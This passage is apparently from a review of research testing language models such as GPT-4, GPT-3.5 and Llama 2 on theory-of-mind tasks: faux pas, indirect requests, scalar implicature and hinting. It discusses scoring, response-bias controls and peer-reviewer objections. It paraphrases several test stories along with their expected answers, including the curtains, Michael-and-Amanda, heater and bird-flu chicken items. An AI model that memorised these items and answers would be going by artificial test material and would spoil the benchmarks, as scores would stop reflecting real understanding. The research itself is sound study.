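GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both recognized that Jill would feel hurt, and sometimes explained why at length. When asked what Lisa knew, GPT-4 replied that the story didn't make this clear. Nearly all the GPT models' errors on this question were noncommittal answers like this one, which people almost never gave. Only two responses out of 349 said that the speaker did know.

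Strachan and colleagues scored only this last question and counted anything other than "no" as wrong, whereas the original test gives credit for a story only if all four answers are right. They had noticed that some people answered "no" when asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, because they did not want to blame a speaker who had forgotten or didn't know. Under the original rule, these people would fail even though they had understood the story.

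To check whether the scoring had produced the result, Strachan and colleagues marked the answers again in two other ways. When they counted all four questions, people's scores fell, but people still outscored both GPT models and Llama 2 still outscored people. The second scheme gave credit for any answer that mentioned "she didn't know" as a possibility, even if the model did not settle on it. This barely raised the GPT models' scores, so most of their wrong answers must have been statements that the story gave too little information, with no mention of the right explanation.

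A model's early answers might also have affected its later ones, because all fifteen faux pas stories came up in one chat. For example, a model that had once replied "unclear" might keep giving that answer. GPT-4's scores did not depend on a story's position. GPT-3.5 did worse on later stories, but not when the researchers shuffled the order, so the stories that originally came later were probably harder for it.

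### Three explanations and a new question

A model could answer "unclear" because it can't infer what Lisa knew, or because it can infer what she probably knew but doesn't commit to that answer. Strachan and colleagues proposed three hypotheses.

- Failure of inference. The model does not work out anything about the speaker's state of mind. Nothing in the story states that it is rude to criticize a friend's new curtains, and a model that cannot bring in this kind of outside knowledge has no way to get from the remark to what Lisa knew.
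- Inability to choose. The model can come up with "she didn't know" and "she knew and said it anyway", but cannot rank them. The researchers call this the Buridan's ass hypothesis, after the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay.
- Excess caution, or "hyperconservatism" in the paper. The model can come up with both explanations and can tell which is likelier, but it does not commit to an answer that the story leaves unproven.

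To tell these possibilities apart, they changed the question from whether Lisa knew to whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know. A model that had failed to infer anything should still be unable to produce the right explanation. A model that could not choose between explanations should offer several as equally plausible. An overcautious model should answer correctly, because the new question requires only the more likely explanation, not certainty.

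GPT-4 answered correctly on all fifteen stories in all fifteen sessions. The researchers had planned to follow up any unclear or wrong answer by asking for the most likely explanation of the remark, but GPT-4 never needed this. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly. It needed the follow-up on about 3% of items and failed to recognize the faux pas on about 9%.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-4 couldn't choose between the two explanations, because a model ranking them at random would not pick the same one 225 times in a row. It is weaker evidence against a simple failure of inference, because the new question supplied the right answer, "she didn't know", and GPT-4 only had to prefer it to the alternative.

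Strachan and colleagues sorted the models' correct answers by the explanations that came with them. A full explanation would say that Alice would have been more careful if she had realized that Emma hadn't yet heard the competition results. Such answers were rare. More often the models repeated facts from the story, and the most common elaboration was circular. In the curtains story, one model answered that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she had made the remark without realizing that Jill had just bought them. People also give circular reasons for correct judgements, so these answers don't prove that the models' judgements were made without understanding, but they do make a perfect score on the new question weaker evidence than it looks.

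The word "excess" is also doubtful. The story doesn't establish whether Lisa knew, so in that sense GPT-4's original answer was accurate. It was wrong by the standard of how people answer, because they take "Did Lisa know?" as a request for the sensible conclusion. A model trained not to assert what its text doesn't support would probably fail to follow this convention. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against fabricated details had this side effect, which fits earlier evidence that GPT models had become more reluctant to answer opinion questions. They did not compare GPT-4 with a version without that training, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

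### A fixed answer would pass

A model that always answered "didn't know" would get full marks on the faux pas test without reading the stories. An anonymous reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour, Reviewer 2, raised a form of this objection, and the journal published the exchange in its *Peer Review Information*.

The reviewer had tried some of the questions on GPT-4 without giving it a story. The reviewer asked fifteen times whether someone "in the story" had said something they shouldn't have, and told GPT-4 to reply with one word. It nearly always answered yes. It also answered yes when the reviewer asked whether it was more likely that a character called Joe knew that another character was in the cubicles. If GPT-4 tends to answer yes even without a story, its score on questions where yes is correct shows little about whether it understood the story.

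Strachan and colleagues could answer the objection about a tendency to say yes. Such a tendency would have produced wrong answers of "yes, she knew", and there were only two of those. A misprinted figure in the manuscript had also misled the reviewer by cutting the new question short. The full question offered both options ("knew or did not know"), so "yes" would not have answered it. But the team accepted that a bias toward "didn't know" would be a serious problem. It could explain both GPT-4's perfect score on the reworded question and Llama 2's near-perfect score on the original one.

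Llama 2 was added to the study because of the reviews. The first manuscript covered only the two GPT models, and Reviewer 1 asked for a model that others could download and retest. Llama 2's odd faux pas score then gave the researchers a second reason to run a control.

They wrote six new stories, each in three versions that differ only in the last remark. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy at school who spent his time alone writing poetry. Ten years later, now confident and sociable, he meets Amanda, who was in his English class, at a reunion. The test-taker has to say whether it is more likely that Amanda recognizes Michael as her old classmate or that she doesn't.

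- In the faux pas version, she tells him about a super awkward boy from her English class who wrote poetry, and hopes that he isn't there tonight. She evidently doesn't know.
- In the neutral version, she asks, "Do you know where the bar is?" This reveals nothing either way.
- In the knowledge-implied version, she asks, "Do you still write poetry?" She evidently knows.

An answer of "didn't know" scored −1, "knew" scored +1, and "unsure" scored 0. For any version, the average is

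(number of "knew" answers − number of "didn't know" answers) ÷ number of all answers

Each model answered each of the eighteen items fifteen times, giving 90 answers per version. A responder that always says "didn't know" scores (0 − 90) ÷ 90 = −1 on the faux pas, neutral and knowledge-implied versions. Its score doesn't change between versions, so it shows no sensitivity to what the speaker said, yet it would get all fifteen stories right on the original test.

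The table sets this responder beside two other invented ones. All three score 100% on the original test.

| Invented responder | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "didn't know" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Says "didn't know" after an insult, otherwise tosses a coin | −1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Uses the clues in each remark | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Comparing answers with those for the neutral version makes the control informative. Relative to that baseline, someone who reads the story properly should shift toward "didn't know" when the speaker blunders and toward "knew" when the speaker's remark reveals what they know.

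### What people and models did with the three versions

The 900 people each answered a single item. Their answers shifted in both directions as expected, and so did those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A bias toward "didn't know" therefore cannot explain the GPT models' success on the reworded question.

Llama 2 answered "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, but its answers to the neutral and knowledge-implied versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). It was not detectably more likely to answer that Amanda recognized Michael when she asked whether he still wrote poetry than when she asked the way to the bar.

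The table shows how often each model and the people answered yes when asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have.

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6% | 19.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15.5% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71.1% | 87.8% |
| Llama 2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 2 reported an offensive remark in every story, including those where the speaker asked about the bar or mentioned a broken alarm clock. GPT-3.5 did so most of the time. GPT-4's figures were close to people's, though people were, if anything, less likely than GPT-4 to call a real faux pas offensive.

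Strachan and colleagues call Llama 2's superiority on the faux pas test "illusory" in their abstract, but in their discussion they say only that it may be. The more cautious claim is better supported. Llama 2 did separate the faux pas version from the neutral one, so it did not always say "didn't know", and it looks more like the middle row of the table of invented responders. The evidence that it did not separate the other two versions is also weak. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by less than two to one.

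The scores of the smaller Llama 2 models are another reason for suspicion, though. Strachan and colleagues also tested a version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of 70 billion. It trailed the larger model by about 29 percentage points on false belief, 30 on hinting and 25 on strange stories, but by only 5 on faux pas. If doing well on the faux pas test required the same understanding as the other tests, the smaller model should have fallen further behind on it. The researchers had some doubts about the quality of the smaller models' answers, because these models often repeated a question instead of answering it and had to try again.

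The control supports the idea that GPT-4 was overly cautious. It also shows that the rewording did not remove all of the excess caution, since GPT-4 sometimes declined to name the likelier explanation even when asked only for that. After a neutral remark, GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people. That seems reasonable, since a neutral remark gives no evidence either way, and people were arguably guessing. But GPT-4 was also unsure in 17 of 90 answers when the remark implied knowledge, while none of the 298 people were. On the new faux pas versions, it was unsure in 6 of 90 answers, although it had been right every time on the earlier stories.

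### Three reviewers, three readings

The reviewers disagreed about what the manuscript's faux pas result meant. Nature Human Behaviour lists Reviewers 1 and 3 as experts on GPT models and Reviewer 2 as an expert on theory of mind.

Reviewer 1 agreed with GPT-4 about the answer itself. The first manuscript illustrated the test with a different story, in which a guest called Uncle Tom tells hosts who have made him an apple pie that he dislikes apple pie. The expected answer is that he didn't know what kind of pie it was. Reviewer 1 wasn't sure, because Tom might have known and wrongly assumed that his hosts remembered his dislike. The same thing had happened to someone close to the reviewer, with a banana cake. On this view, a test that penalizes the answer "it's unclear" is a questionable measure of theory of mind.

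The data partly supported this. Only 78.40% of people gave the expected answer about the apple pie, the second-lowest figure for any item. Strachan and colleagues replaced the example with the curtains story, where 92.16% did. Because people largely agree about the curtains, GPT-4's hesitation looks stranger in the published paper than it would have with the pie story. Another story was ambiguously worded. The question was whether Alice realized that Emma hadn't heard the competition results, and Alice does seem to realize this just after she speaks. The researchers accepted either answer, and leaving the story out did not change the overall pattern.

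Reviewer 3 thought that the paper undersold its findings. The reviewer considered GPT-4 "absolutely at human level", blamed the trouble with faux pas on safety training, and saw it as a problem with the ChatGPT product more than with the model. The reviewer also wanted the abstract to say that the experiments conclusively demonstrated human-level theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues agreed that they had been too cautious and rewrote the abstract, but the published version says only that the models' behaviour is consistent with the outputs of human reasoning about minds.

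Reviewer 2 twice recommended against publication. The reviewer did not find it useful to show that GPT-4 can pass tests that psychologists have been publishing for decades. A child who correctly multiplies 241 by 3,728 has probably learned to multiply, but the same answer doesn't show this of a machine whose training data contained ten thousand copies of it. The machine's errors on new problems are then more informative than its success on that one. The reviewer was also unimpressed by the finding that people fail some of Ullman's altered stories, because people get multiplication wrong too, and what matters is how and why the errors occur.

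Reviewer 2 also objected to the caution hypothesis. A hint leaves something unsaid, as a faux pas does, so if GPT-4 held back whenever a story was incomplete, it should have failed the hinting task. Yet it did better there than people. Strachan and colleagues replied that the hinting task asks an open question, which invites speculation, whereas the faux pas question requires the model to speculate and then commit to a yes or no. The distinction is plausible, but they drew it after seeing the scores. Testing it would require asking a model both an open question and a yes-or-no question about the same story, for hints as well as faux pas.

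In support, they cited *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023), which examined whether models can turn beliefs about characters into decisions. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to choose which character to comfort in twenty faux pas stories. Its score depended strongly on the prompt. It did far better with Foresee and Reflect, a prompt that has the model think ahead about what may happen and what would help, than with the alternatives. So GPT-4 could use what was in the stories, but did not reliably do so unless the instructions led it to.

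Much of the disagreement arose because the reviewers had different concerns about the test. Reviewer 1 doubted the answer key, Reviewer 3 wanted to know what GPT-4 could do at its best, and Reviewer 2 asked whether anything simpler could produce the scores. The control with three versions is the strongest reply to Reviewer 2, because the stories were new and a model could not pass by always giving the same answer. In a second report, Reviewer 2 praised the extra work and raised no particular complaint about that experiment, but said that the changes as a whole had not altered the recommendation. Reviewer 1 welcomed the revision but agreed that nobody should draw very general conclusions from it. The journal accepted the paper.

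### The same test with other prompts and other scoring

Several other groups gave faux pas stories to models of the same period, and GPT-4's scores range from 27% to 92%. Much of that range comes from differences in how the groups asked the questions and scored the answers.

The earliest, *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023), used the ten original stories and ten control stories in which nobody commits a faux pas. In one of the original stories, James gives Richard a toy aeroplane and later drops it while they are playing. Richard tells him not to worry, because he never liked the toy, which someone gave him for his birthday. In the matching control, the owner of a dropped toy car says only that it was an accident.

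The researchers first let the models answer freely when asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, but the replies were hard to mark. Eighteen of ChatGPT's twenty replies contained the correct answer, but all twenty hedged. The researchers worried about the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people credit a program with understanding because its replies sound intelligent. A reader who sees the right answer in a fluent reply may not notice that the reply gives no definite answer.

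They then told the models to reply with only "yes" or "no" and, when in doubt, to give the most probable answer. ChatGPT was now right about what the speaker knew or remembered in seven of the ten faux pas stories, but it recognized that someone had said something wrong in only six. It got all four questions right in three stories. The best models of the fourteen tested did so in four, and children aged nine to eleven average 8.2.

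These results only partly fit the caution hypothesis. Seven out of ten is much better than GPT-3.5's near-zero score on Strachan and colleagues' original question, as one would expect if permission to guess helps. But caution doesn't explain the failure to notice four of the ten blunders, whereas both GPT models in the later study almost always recognized the offence. The two studies used different prompts and different versions of ChatGPT, and ten stories are too few to say which difference was responsible.

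Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg also asked models to write faux pas stories. ChatGPT produced eight usable stories out of ten, but in each of these it stated outright what the speaker had failed to realize, for instance that the woman Clair was complaining about was a guest at the same dinner party. None of GPT-3's ten stories contained a real faux pas. In one, a boy named John is embarrassed because he forgot that his father was bad at maths.

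The larger study by Shapira and colleagues used 22 faux pas stories and 22 controls. GPT-4's score of 27% there was for stories with all four answers right. On individual questions it scored 74%, and the two figures are consistent. If a model gets each question right with probability 0.74, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right with probability

0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30

which is close to the 27% it achieved. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 55% on individual questions, so GPT-4 clearly beat that strategy on questions, though not on whole stories. The prompt again told the model to choose the most probable answer when in doubt, so it already allowed for the kind of guess that Strachan and colleagues' rewording asks for. GPT-4 still fell well short of perfect. The 74% covers all four questions and both kinds of story, however, and does not show how often GPT-4 was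 right about what the speaker knew.

The models seem to have done better on multiple-choice questions, which leave less room to hedge than written answers do. On *ToMBench* (2024), a multiple-choice collection of eight theory-of-mind tasks, people averaged 85.4% and the best GPT-4 version 75.3%. The models did relatively well on its faux pas questions.

The highest faux pas score for GPT-4 comes from Holl-Etten and colleagues (2026), who collected their data in November 2023. They wanted to know whether a chatbot could help autistic people make sense of social situations. They used a longer test, designed for adults, with six scored questions per story, including how the offended person felt and why the speaker made the remark. They ran it ten times each in English and German. GPT-4 scored 92% in both languages, compared with 95% for 59 adults in an earlier study. GPT-3.5 scored 84% in English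 and 80% in German.

Holl-Etten and colleagues offer several reasons why GPT-4 scored so much higher than the roughly 60% in the earlier study. Their prompt asked for the single most likely answer and told the model to imagine itself in the characters' position. They used different questions and a later version of GPT-4. They also recorded uncertainty separately, so an answer containing "maybe" could still earn the point. This scoring change probably mattered less than the prompt, since more generous marking had helped the GPT models little in the earlier study.

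The two scores may not conflict much, because they measure different things. The researchers dropped one faux pas story for missing data, which left nine stories worth six points each, or 54 points in total. In English GPT-4 averaged 49.6, so it lost 4.4 points per run. If it lost all of them on the question about what the speaker knew or remembered, it would have got that question right in only 4.6 of the nine stories, or 51%, while still scoring 92% overall. The totals do not show which questions GPT-4 missed. But on two stories, about an apartment and a competition, it averaged exactly five points out of six in both languages, as it would if it missed the same question every time.

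When the prompt demanded one most likely answer, GPT-4 usually gave one, but it still often hedged. Holl-Etten and colleagues found words such as "maybe" or "probably" in 42% of its answers in German, and the English counts work out at about 36%. GPT-3.5 hedged less, at 30% in English, although it was less accurate. On another test of social stories, people had hedged in only about 6% of their answers. The researchers see GPT-4's hedging as a drawback for autistic users, who may want clear guidance, but they also note that a "maybe" could reflect real uncertainty or just a style learned in training.

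Holl-Etten and colleagues also used a test that does not ask what a speaker knew. The Social Stories Questionnaire presents short dialogues, and the reader picks out any line that could upset someone. GPT-4 found 63% of the upsetting lines in English and 67% in German, about the same as adults in an earlier study (60% for men and 70% for women). On average, it found nine or more of the ten blatant remarks but only three or four of the ten subtle ones. Caution is a poor explanation for these misses, because a cautious model should flag too many lines.

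All these scores come from models released by the end of 2023. De Haan and colleagues have since found that newer reasoning models change their answers less when the wording changes. But *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) still cites older results as evidence against advanced reasoning in language models, including that children can pinpoint the faux pas in twice as many stories as models can. This comparison matches the early test on ten stories, where the two best models got four right and children average 8.2. Both models were versions of Google's Flan-T5, a much smaller system than GPT-4, which was not among the fourteen models tested.

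## Indirect requests and what the speaker knows

In an indirect-request test, the reader uses what the story shows about the speaker's knowledge to work out what a remark means. In the faux pas test, the reader instead works back from a tactless remark to what the speaker didn't know.

Understanding an indirect request takes two abilities. A reader has to recognize that "it's cold in here" can be a request, and for what, and then use what the speaker knows to decide whether it is one this time. A guest who says it on arriving probably wants the host to turn on the heater, but a guest who has just watched the host fail to start the heater is probably only complaining. Someone who interprets the sentence as a request every time can do well on a test of recognition without considering what the speaker knows.

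Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, point out how much a listener has to infer from an indirect request. "Can you turn on the heater?" names the action and takes a form that English speakers commonly use for requests, but "It's cold in here" does neither. They also cite research in which autistic children understood and complied with indirect requests, sometimes more reliably than typically developing children. Recognizing a request may therefore take less reasoning about other people's minds than it seems to.

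### One remark, two readings

Trott and Bergen modelled their experiment on the false-belief task. Each short passage ends with a remark that may or may not be a request, and includes an obstacle that would prevent anyone from granting it. The reader always knows about the obstacle, but the speaker knows about it in only some passages.

Here is a passage of this kind, with invented details. You and Jonathan have just arrived at a cabin.

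- Jonathan doesn't know. He goes out to fetch the bags. While he is outside, you switch on the heater, which sparks and dies. He comes back and says, "It's cold in here." He thinks the heater works, so he is probably asking you to turn it on.
- Jonathan knows. He is standing beside you when the heater sparks and dies. A few minutes later he says, "It's cold in here." He knows you can't turn it on, so he is probably just complaining.

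Jonathan is away fetching the bags, just as Maxi is away playing, so neither knows what the reader knows. A reader who judged only from their own knowledge would say in both versions of the story that Jonathan isn't asking for the heater, because they know it is broken.

Trott and Bergen divide the task into two steps, which they call sampling and deploying. The reader must determine what Jonathan knows (sampling) and then use it to interpret his remark (deploying). A passage can make sampling easy by stating that Jonathan doesn't know about the broken heater, or leave the reader to infer this from his absence.

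In the 2018 study, people chose between two paraphrases of the remark, one a request and the other literal. What the speaker knew affected their choice, and how well people reasoned about mental states explained some of the variation in this effect. Trott and Bergen (2020), in *When Do Comprehenders Mentalize for Pragmatic Inference?*, found that people who were better at reasoning about mental states interpreted the remark better when the passage stated what the speaker knew. The relation was weak or absent when people had to infer the speaker's knowledge from events. So even in people, a correct answer to this harder-looking version is not strong evidence of the ability the passages were meant to measure.

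### GPT-3 hears a request every time

Jones and colleagues included sixteen pairs of passages from the 2020 study in their test battery, EPITOME. They wanted to know whether exposure to language is enough to produce human-like answers, so their main model was GPT-3-davinci-002. OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions but had not trained it by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers, which would have given it another source of information.

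The table gives average scores on the six tests. Scalar implicature, which concerns words like "some", has two versions.

| Test | What the test-taker does | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Says where a character thinks an object is | 74% | 83% |
| Recursive mindreading | Follows up to seven nested mental states | 73% | 85% |
| Short story | Explains the feelings of characters in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
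| Strange stories | Explains why someone said something not literally true | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect request | Says whether a remark is a request | 50% | 62% |
| Scalar implicature with "some" | Bets on how many objects have a property | 25% | 56% |
| Scalar implicature with numbers | Bets on how many objects have a property | 45% | 72% |

GPT-3's lead on the Hemingway story probably reflects good reading comprehension. It answered all the plain comprehension questions correctly, and people who did the same averaged 57% on the questions about feelings. The recursive mindreading test uses chains such as "Anne knows that Bob believes that Charlie saw". People stayed above chance at all seven levels, while GPT-3 fell to chance beyond the fifth. Its score did not drop this way on equally long chains about ordinary facts, such as who shares a class with whose sister.

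In the indirect-request test, 69 people each read eight passages and answered yes or no when asked whether the character was making a request. Jones and colleagues tested GPT-3 by comparing the probabilities it gave "Yes" and "No" as the next word. "Yes" was more likely for every passage, so GPT-3 was right whenever the speaker didn't know about the obstacle and wrong whenever the speaker did, for an accuracy of 50%.

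The difference between 50% and people's 62% was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and Jones and colleagues count this among the three tests on which GPT-3's accuracy matched people's. But the two scores come from very different behaviour. Let a be the share of "yes" answers when the speaker doesn't know about the obstacle, and b the share when the speaker does. If both kinds of passage are equally common, then

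accuracy = (a + (1 − b)) ÷ 2 = 0.5 + (a − b) ÷ 2

The score depends only on how much the answers change between the two conditions. People's score of 62% means they said "yes" about 24 percentage points more often when the speaker didn't know. GPT-3 said "yes" every time in both conditions, so its answers didn't change at all.

People's score looks low partly because the passages have no strictly correct answers. Jonathan may know that the heater is broken and still want a blanket, or he may think it works and just be remarking on the cold. So Jones and colleagues use "accuracy" here to mean how much the answers reflect the speaker's knowledge.

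Jones and colleagues also tested the effect of the speaker's knowledge directly. The effect was clear in people (p < 0.001) but not detectable in GPT-3 (p = 0.17), even though the measure for GPT-3 could register changes much smaller than a switch from yes to no. As an invented example, suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.80 and "No" 0.10 when Jonathan doesn't know about the heater, and these change to 0.50 and 0.25 when he does. The model says yes both times, but the ratio falls from 8 to 2, which would show that his knowledge made a difference. With only sixteen pairs of passages, the test could have missed a small effect, as they acknowledge.

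GPT-3 did not make the mistake of a self-centred reader, who would have said no every time because they couldn't set aside their own knowledge of the broken heater. GPT-3 may have learned that people use remarks like these as requests. Trott and Bergen introduce "it's cold in here" as a stock example of an indirect request, and GPT-3's training text could well have included the remark with that explanation. GPT-3 may also simply have favoured "yes". Adding passages that end in a plainly literal remark would separate these explanations.

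Size made no difference. The four base GPT-3 models, which had no instruction tuning, scored 58%, 50%, 47% and 47%, from smallest to largest.

### Whether the model's predictions explain people's answers

Jones and colleagues then asked whether people might be relying on the same language patterns as GPT-3. They predicted people's answers from the model's probabilities alone, then added what the character knew to see whether the prediction improved. If the probabilities had already reflected everything that influenced people's answers, adding this would not have helped.

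It did help, for indirect requests and for the other three tests analysed this way. This was almost certain for indirect requests, because GPT-3's probabilities hardly varied with the speaker's knowledge and so could not have explained an effect of that knowledge on people.

The false-belief stories test the idea better, because GPT-3's probabilities did change in them with what the character knew. But taking those probabilities into account barely weakened the effect of the character's knowledge on people, and the statistic that measures it fell from 31.7 to 30.4. People evidently used information about the character that GPT-3's predictions didn't contain, although a better model might capture more of it.

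### "Some" from a speaker who hasn't seen everything

The scalar implicature test applies the same logic to different language. If someone says that some of the pizzas have cheese in the crust, listeners usually infer that not all do, because a speaker who knew that all did would have said so. The inference fails if the speaker has checked only part of the order.

Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, showed that people take the speaker's knowledge into account as they read. (This is L. Bergen, not the Benjamin Bergen who worked with Trott.) Participants read sentences containing "some" at their own pace. Whether the speaker was in a position to know if "all" was true immediately affected what readers inferred, but it had no effect when a sentence stated the same meaning literally.

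Jones and colleagues wrote forty passages for their version. In one, David orders three pizzas of a kind that almost always has cheese in the crust. The participant divides $100 among the possible answers, from none to three, and then bets again after David reports what he has seen. In the version with numbers, two of his reports work like this:

- He has looked at all three pizzas and says that one has cheese in the crust. He would have mentioned any others, so the money should go on exactly one.
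- He has looked at one pizza and says that one has cheese in the crust. He can't know about the other two, which probably have it as well, so betting on three is still sensible.

People's bets followed this logic in every planned comparison. GPT-3 went wrong when David had seen every pizza and said that one had cheese, because it still gave a higher probability to two having cheese than to one. Its probabilities were reasonable when he had seen only part of the order. That is less impressive, though, because a model would also get those cases right if it made little use of the information about David and relied mostly on the opening statement that these pizzas almost always have cheese.

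The version with "some" is harder to interpret because people didn't behave as expected either. They inferred "not all" even when David had looked at only one or two pizzas. Jones and colleagues suggest the wording was ambiguous, since "some of the pizzas" could mean some of those he had looked at. GPT-3 reversed the expected pattern, favouring three over two when David had looked at all the pizzas and two over three when he hadn't.

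Jones and colleagues conclude from the two tests that language models may have specific difficulty using what a speaker knows to infer what the speaker means. They note that a model can lose information while picking up the speaker's knowledge, keeping track of it or applying it. They say that the gaps between GPT-3 and people were largest on these tests, but this is clearly true only of scalar implicature, because the gap on indirect requests was 12 points, the same as on recursive mindreading. Their stronger evidence is that larger models did better on false belief and strange stories, but not on indirect requests or the version of scalar implicature with numbers. All of these models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the pattern might not hold for models trained differently.

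### What the listener should do

In a later experiment, described in *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in November 2024. They simulated a scene between two characters with separate memories and had the model choose the listener's next action from four options, instead of choosing an interpretation. Some of the remarks came from Trott and Bergen's passages.

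In one scene, the speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, the listener should explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. In other versions, the model also received statements about what each character knew about the other's knowledge, which should have made the task easier.

GPT-4o-mini often chose the wrong action, whatever the type of remark, and the extra statements did not consistently help. Lombardi and Lenci take this as evidence that models rely on learned patterns instead of reasoning about beliefs. The result does suggest that the difficulty extended beyond GPT-3 and beyond questions that a model can answer with "yes".

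But it is weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers tested only one small model and gave no human scores on the same scenes. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. When both characters know about the broken handle, and each knows that the other knows, the expected answer treats the question as a literal one about whether the window will still open. Many people would take it as a request to try anyway.

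### The hinting task and its conflicting scores

The hinting task tests recognition of hints. Every story in it ends with one, so a test-taker that treats all remarks as requests, as GPT-3 did, will correctly take each hint as a request. It then only has to say what the speaker wants, which in Rosa's case is help with her bags.

In 2023, two groups reached very different results with the same families of models. Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux, psychiatric researchers in Versailles, tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and later with GPT-4 in *Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?* (2023). According to a summary by Holl-Etten and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 40–45%, rising to 60–80% with more help, and GPT-4 scored about 67%. GPT-4's score was close to the 69% that people with schizophrenia had scored in an earlier study, while healthy adults score about 80%. In the study by Strachan and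 colleagues, however, GPT-3.5 scored about 90% and GPT-4 nearly 100%.

A change in the model between the studies can hardly explain the gap for GPT-4, because Brunet-Gouet and colleagues used the version dated 14 March 2023 and Strachan and colleagues collected their answers in April. Such a change is a more plausible explanation for GPT-3.5, since the first Versailles results came out in mid-February.

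The wording of the question mattered. Brunet-Gouet and colleagues tried to help GPT-3.5 in two ways. They added cues to the story that the speaker was trying to communicate something, or they asked specifically about the character's intentions. Holl-Etten and colleagues credit both kinds of help with the improvement, but Brunet-Gouet and colleagues report in their abstract that only the specific question raised the scores. An earlier version of their study, *Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023), concludes that ChatGPT could talk about a character's intentions when the question directed it to them, but did not regularly do so unprompted. GPT-4 similarly improved on the faux pas test when Strachan and colleagues reworded the question. But it already did well on the hinting task without rewording, so rewording doesn't explain that result.

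The original hinting task gives people another chance after an incomplete answer. Strachan and colleagues removed this and gave credit only for a complete first answer. The stricter rule should have lowered scores, but GPT-4 still scored far higher than it did in the Versailles study, where it needed additional prompts to give more accurate answers.

The remaining possible explanation is how uncertain answers were marked. In most cases GPT-3.5 gave the Versailles researchers several possible interpretations, often including the right one. A marker who accepts such a list will give a much higher score than one who requires a single answer. This could explain a good part of the gap for GPT-3.5, but probably not all of it. If every answer was marked as a pass or a fail, accepting lists could raise GPT-3.5's score from 45% to 90% only if about four in five of its failed answers contained the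 right interpretation. For GPT-4's score to rise from 67% to nearly 100%, almost all of its failed answers would have to contain it.

Chance may also have played a part. The first Versailles report was presented as a single case study, while Strachan and colleagues averaged fifteen chats. Together, these differences could explain GPT-3.5's results, but only part of GPT-4's low score in Versailles. Having both groups mark the same answers would show how much the scores depend on who marks them.

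### Hints for newer models

Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because a model has to pick one interpretation. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) covered seven kinds of language use, including indirect speech, with the literal reading as one of the wrong options. Its items were not specifically designed to require theory of mind. *ToMBench* later included the hinting task.

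The most recent results come from *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models on 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-v3.2, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-k2. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in different orders, and had to give only a letter, with no reasoning.

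The collection has 99 hinting questions. In one, bird flu has broken out in Guangdong, and a student called Chen Wei is delighted to find a roast chicken at half price. At the till, the woman behind him asks whether he has seen any news recently. The right answer is that she is hinting the chicken may not be safe. The wrong options are that she wants his opinion on politics, that she is making small talk, and that she thinks the chicken is too cheap.

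Across all 46 tasks, the Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. Tong and colleagues separate the tasks they consider new from established ones, which include hinting. On most of the established questions, the average score across all models was 90–100%. These scores cover other tasks as well as hinting, but they suggest that the best models can now recognize a hint fairly easily when given four options.

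However, two trained annotators chose the same answer for only 83% of the hinting questions, compared with 99% for sarcasm and 96% for lies. Tong and colleagues then revised or discarded the questions they judged faulty. GPT-5.1 had written most of the collection's questions from human examples and drafted answers to them, which may have given it an advantage when it took the test.

None of this shows whether newer models take into account what the speaker knows, because the chicken story has only one version. In a second version, the woman could have just landed from abroad and say that she hasn't heard any news for a month. She would then probably be asking a real question, and a model that still interpreted it as a warning would be making the same mistake as GPT-3.

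Two other tasks in *CogToM* come closer to testing this. One requires the model to work out what characters know from what they could see, which is the sampling step in Trott and Bergen's account. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on it, compared with 96% on questions about hidden emotions. That is surprisingly low for such a basic step, although the instruction to answer without reasoning may have contributed.

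The other is scalar implicature. When Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write new questions of this kind, its stories were suitable, but three batches in a row failed review because the numbers in the options were wrong for the task. A researcher had to set the numbers by hand in more than a hundred stories. This doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would fail the test, since writing a good question is harder than answering one, but its mistakes were in working out which numbers fit what the speaker had seen.

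## Irony and sarcasm

Irony also depends on what the speaker knows. For example, Nina's brother tries to mend her bicycle but makes it worse, and she tells him, "Great work." To recognize the irony, a listener has to see that the remark doesn't fit the facts, that Nina knows this, and that she means her brother to notice. If the bicycle worked, she would be praising him. If she hadn't looked at it yet, she would be mistaken. If she had seen the damage but wanted him to think she was pleased, she would be telling a white lie.

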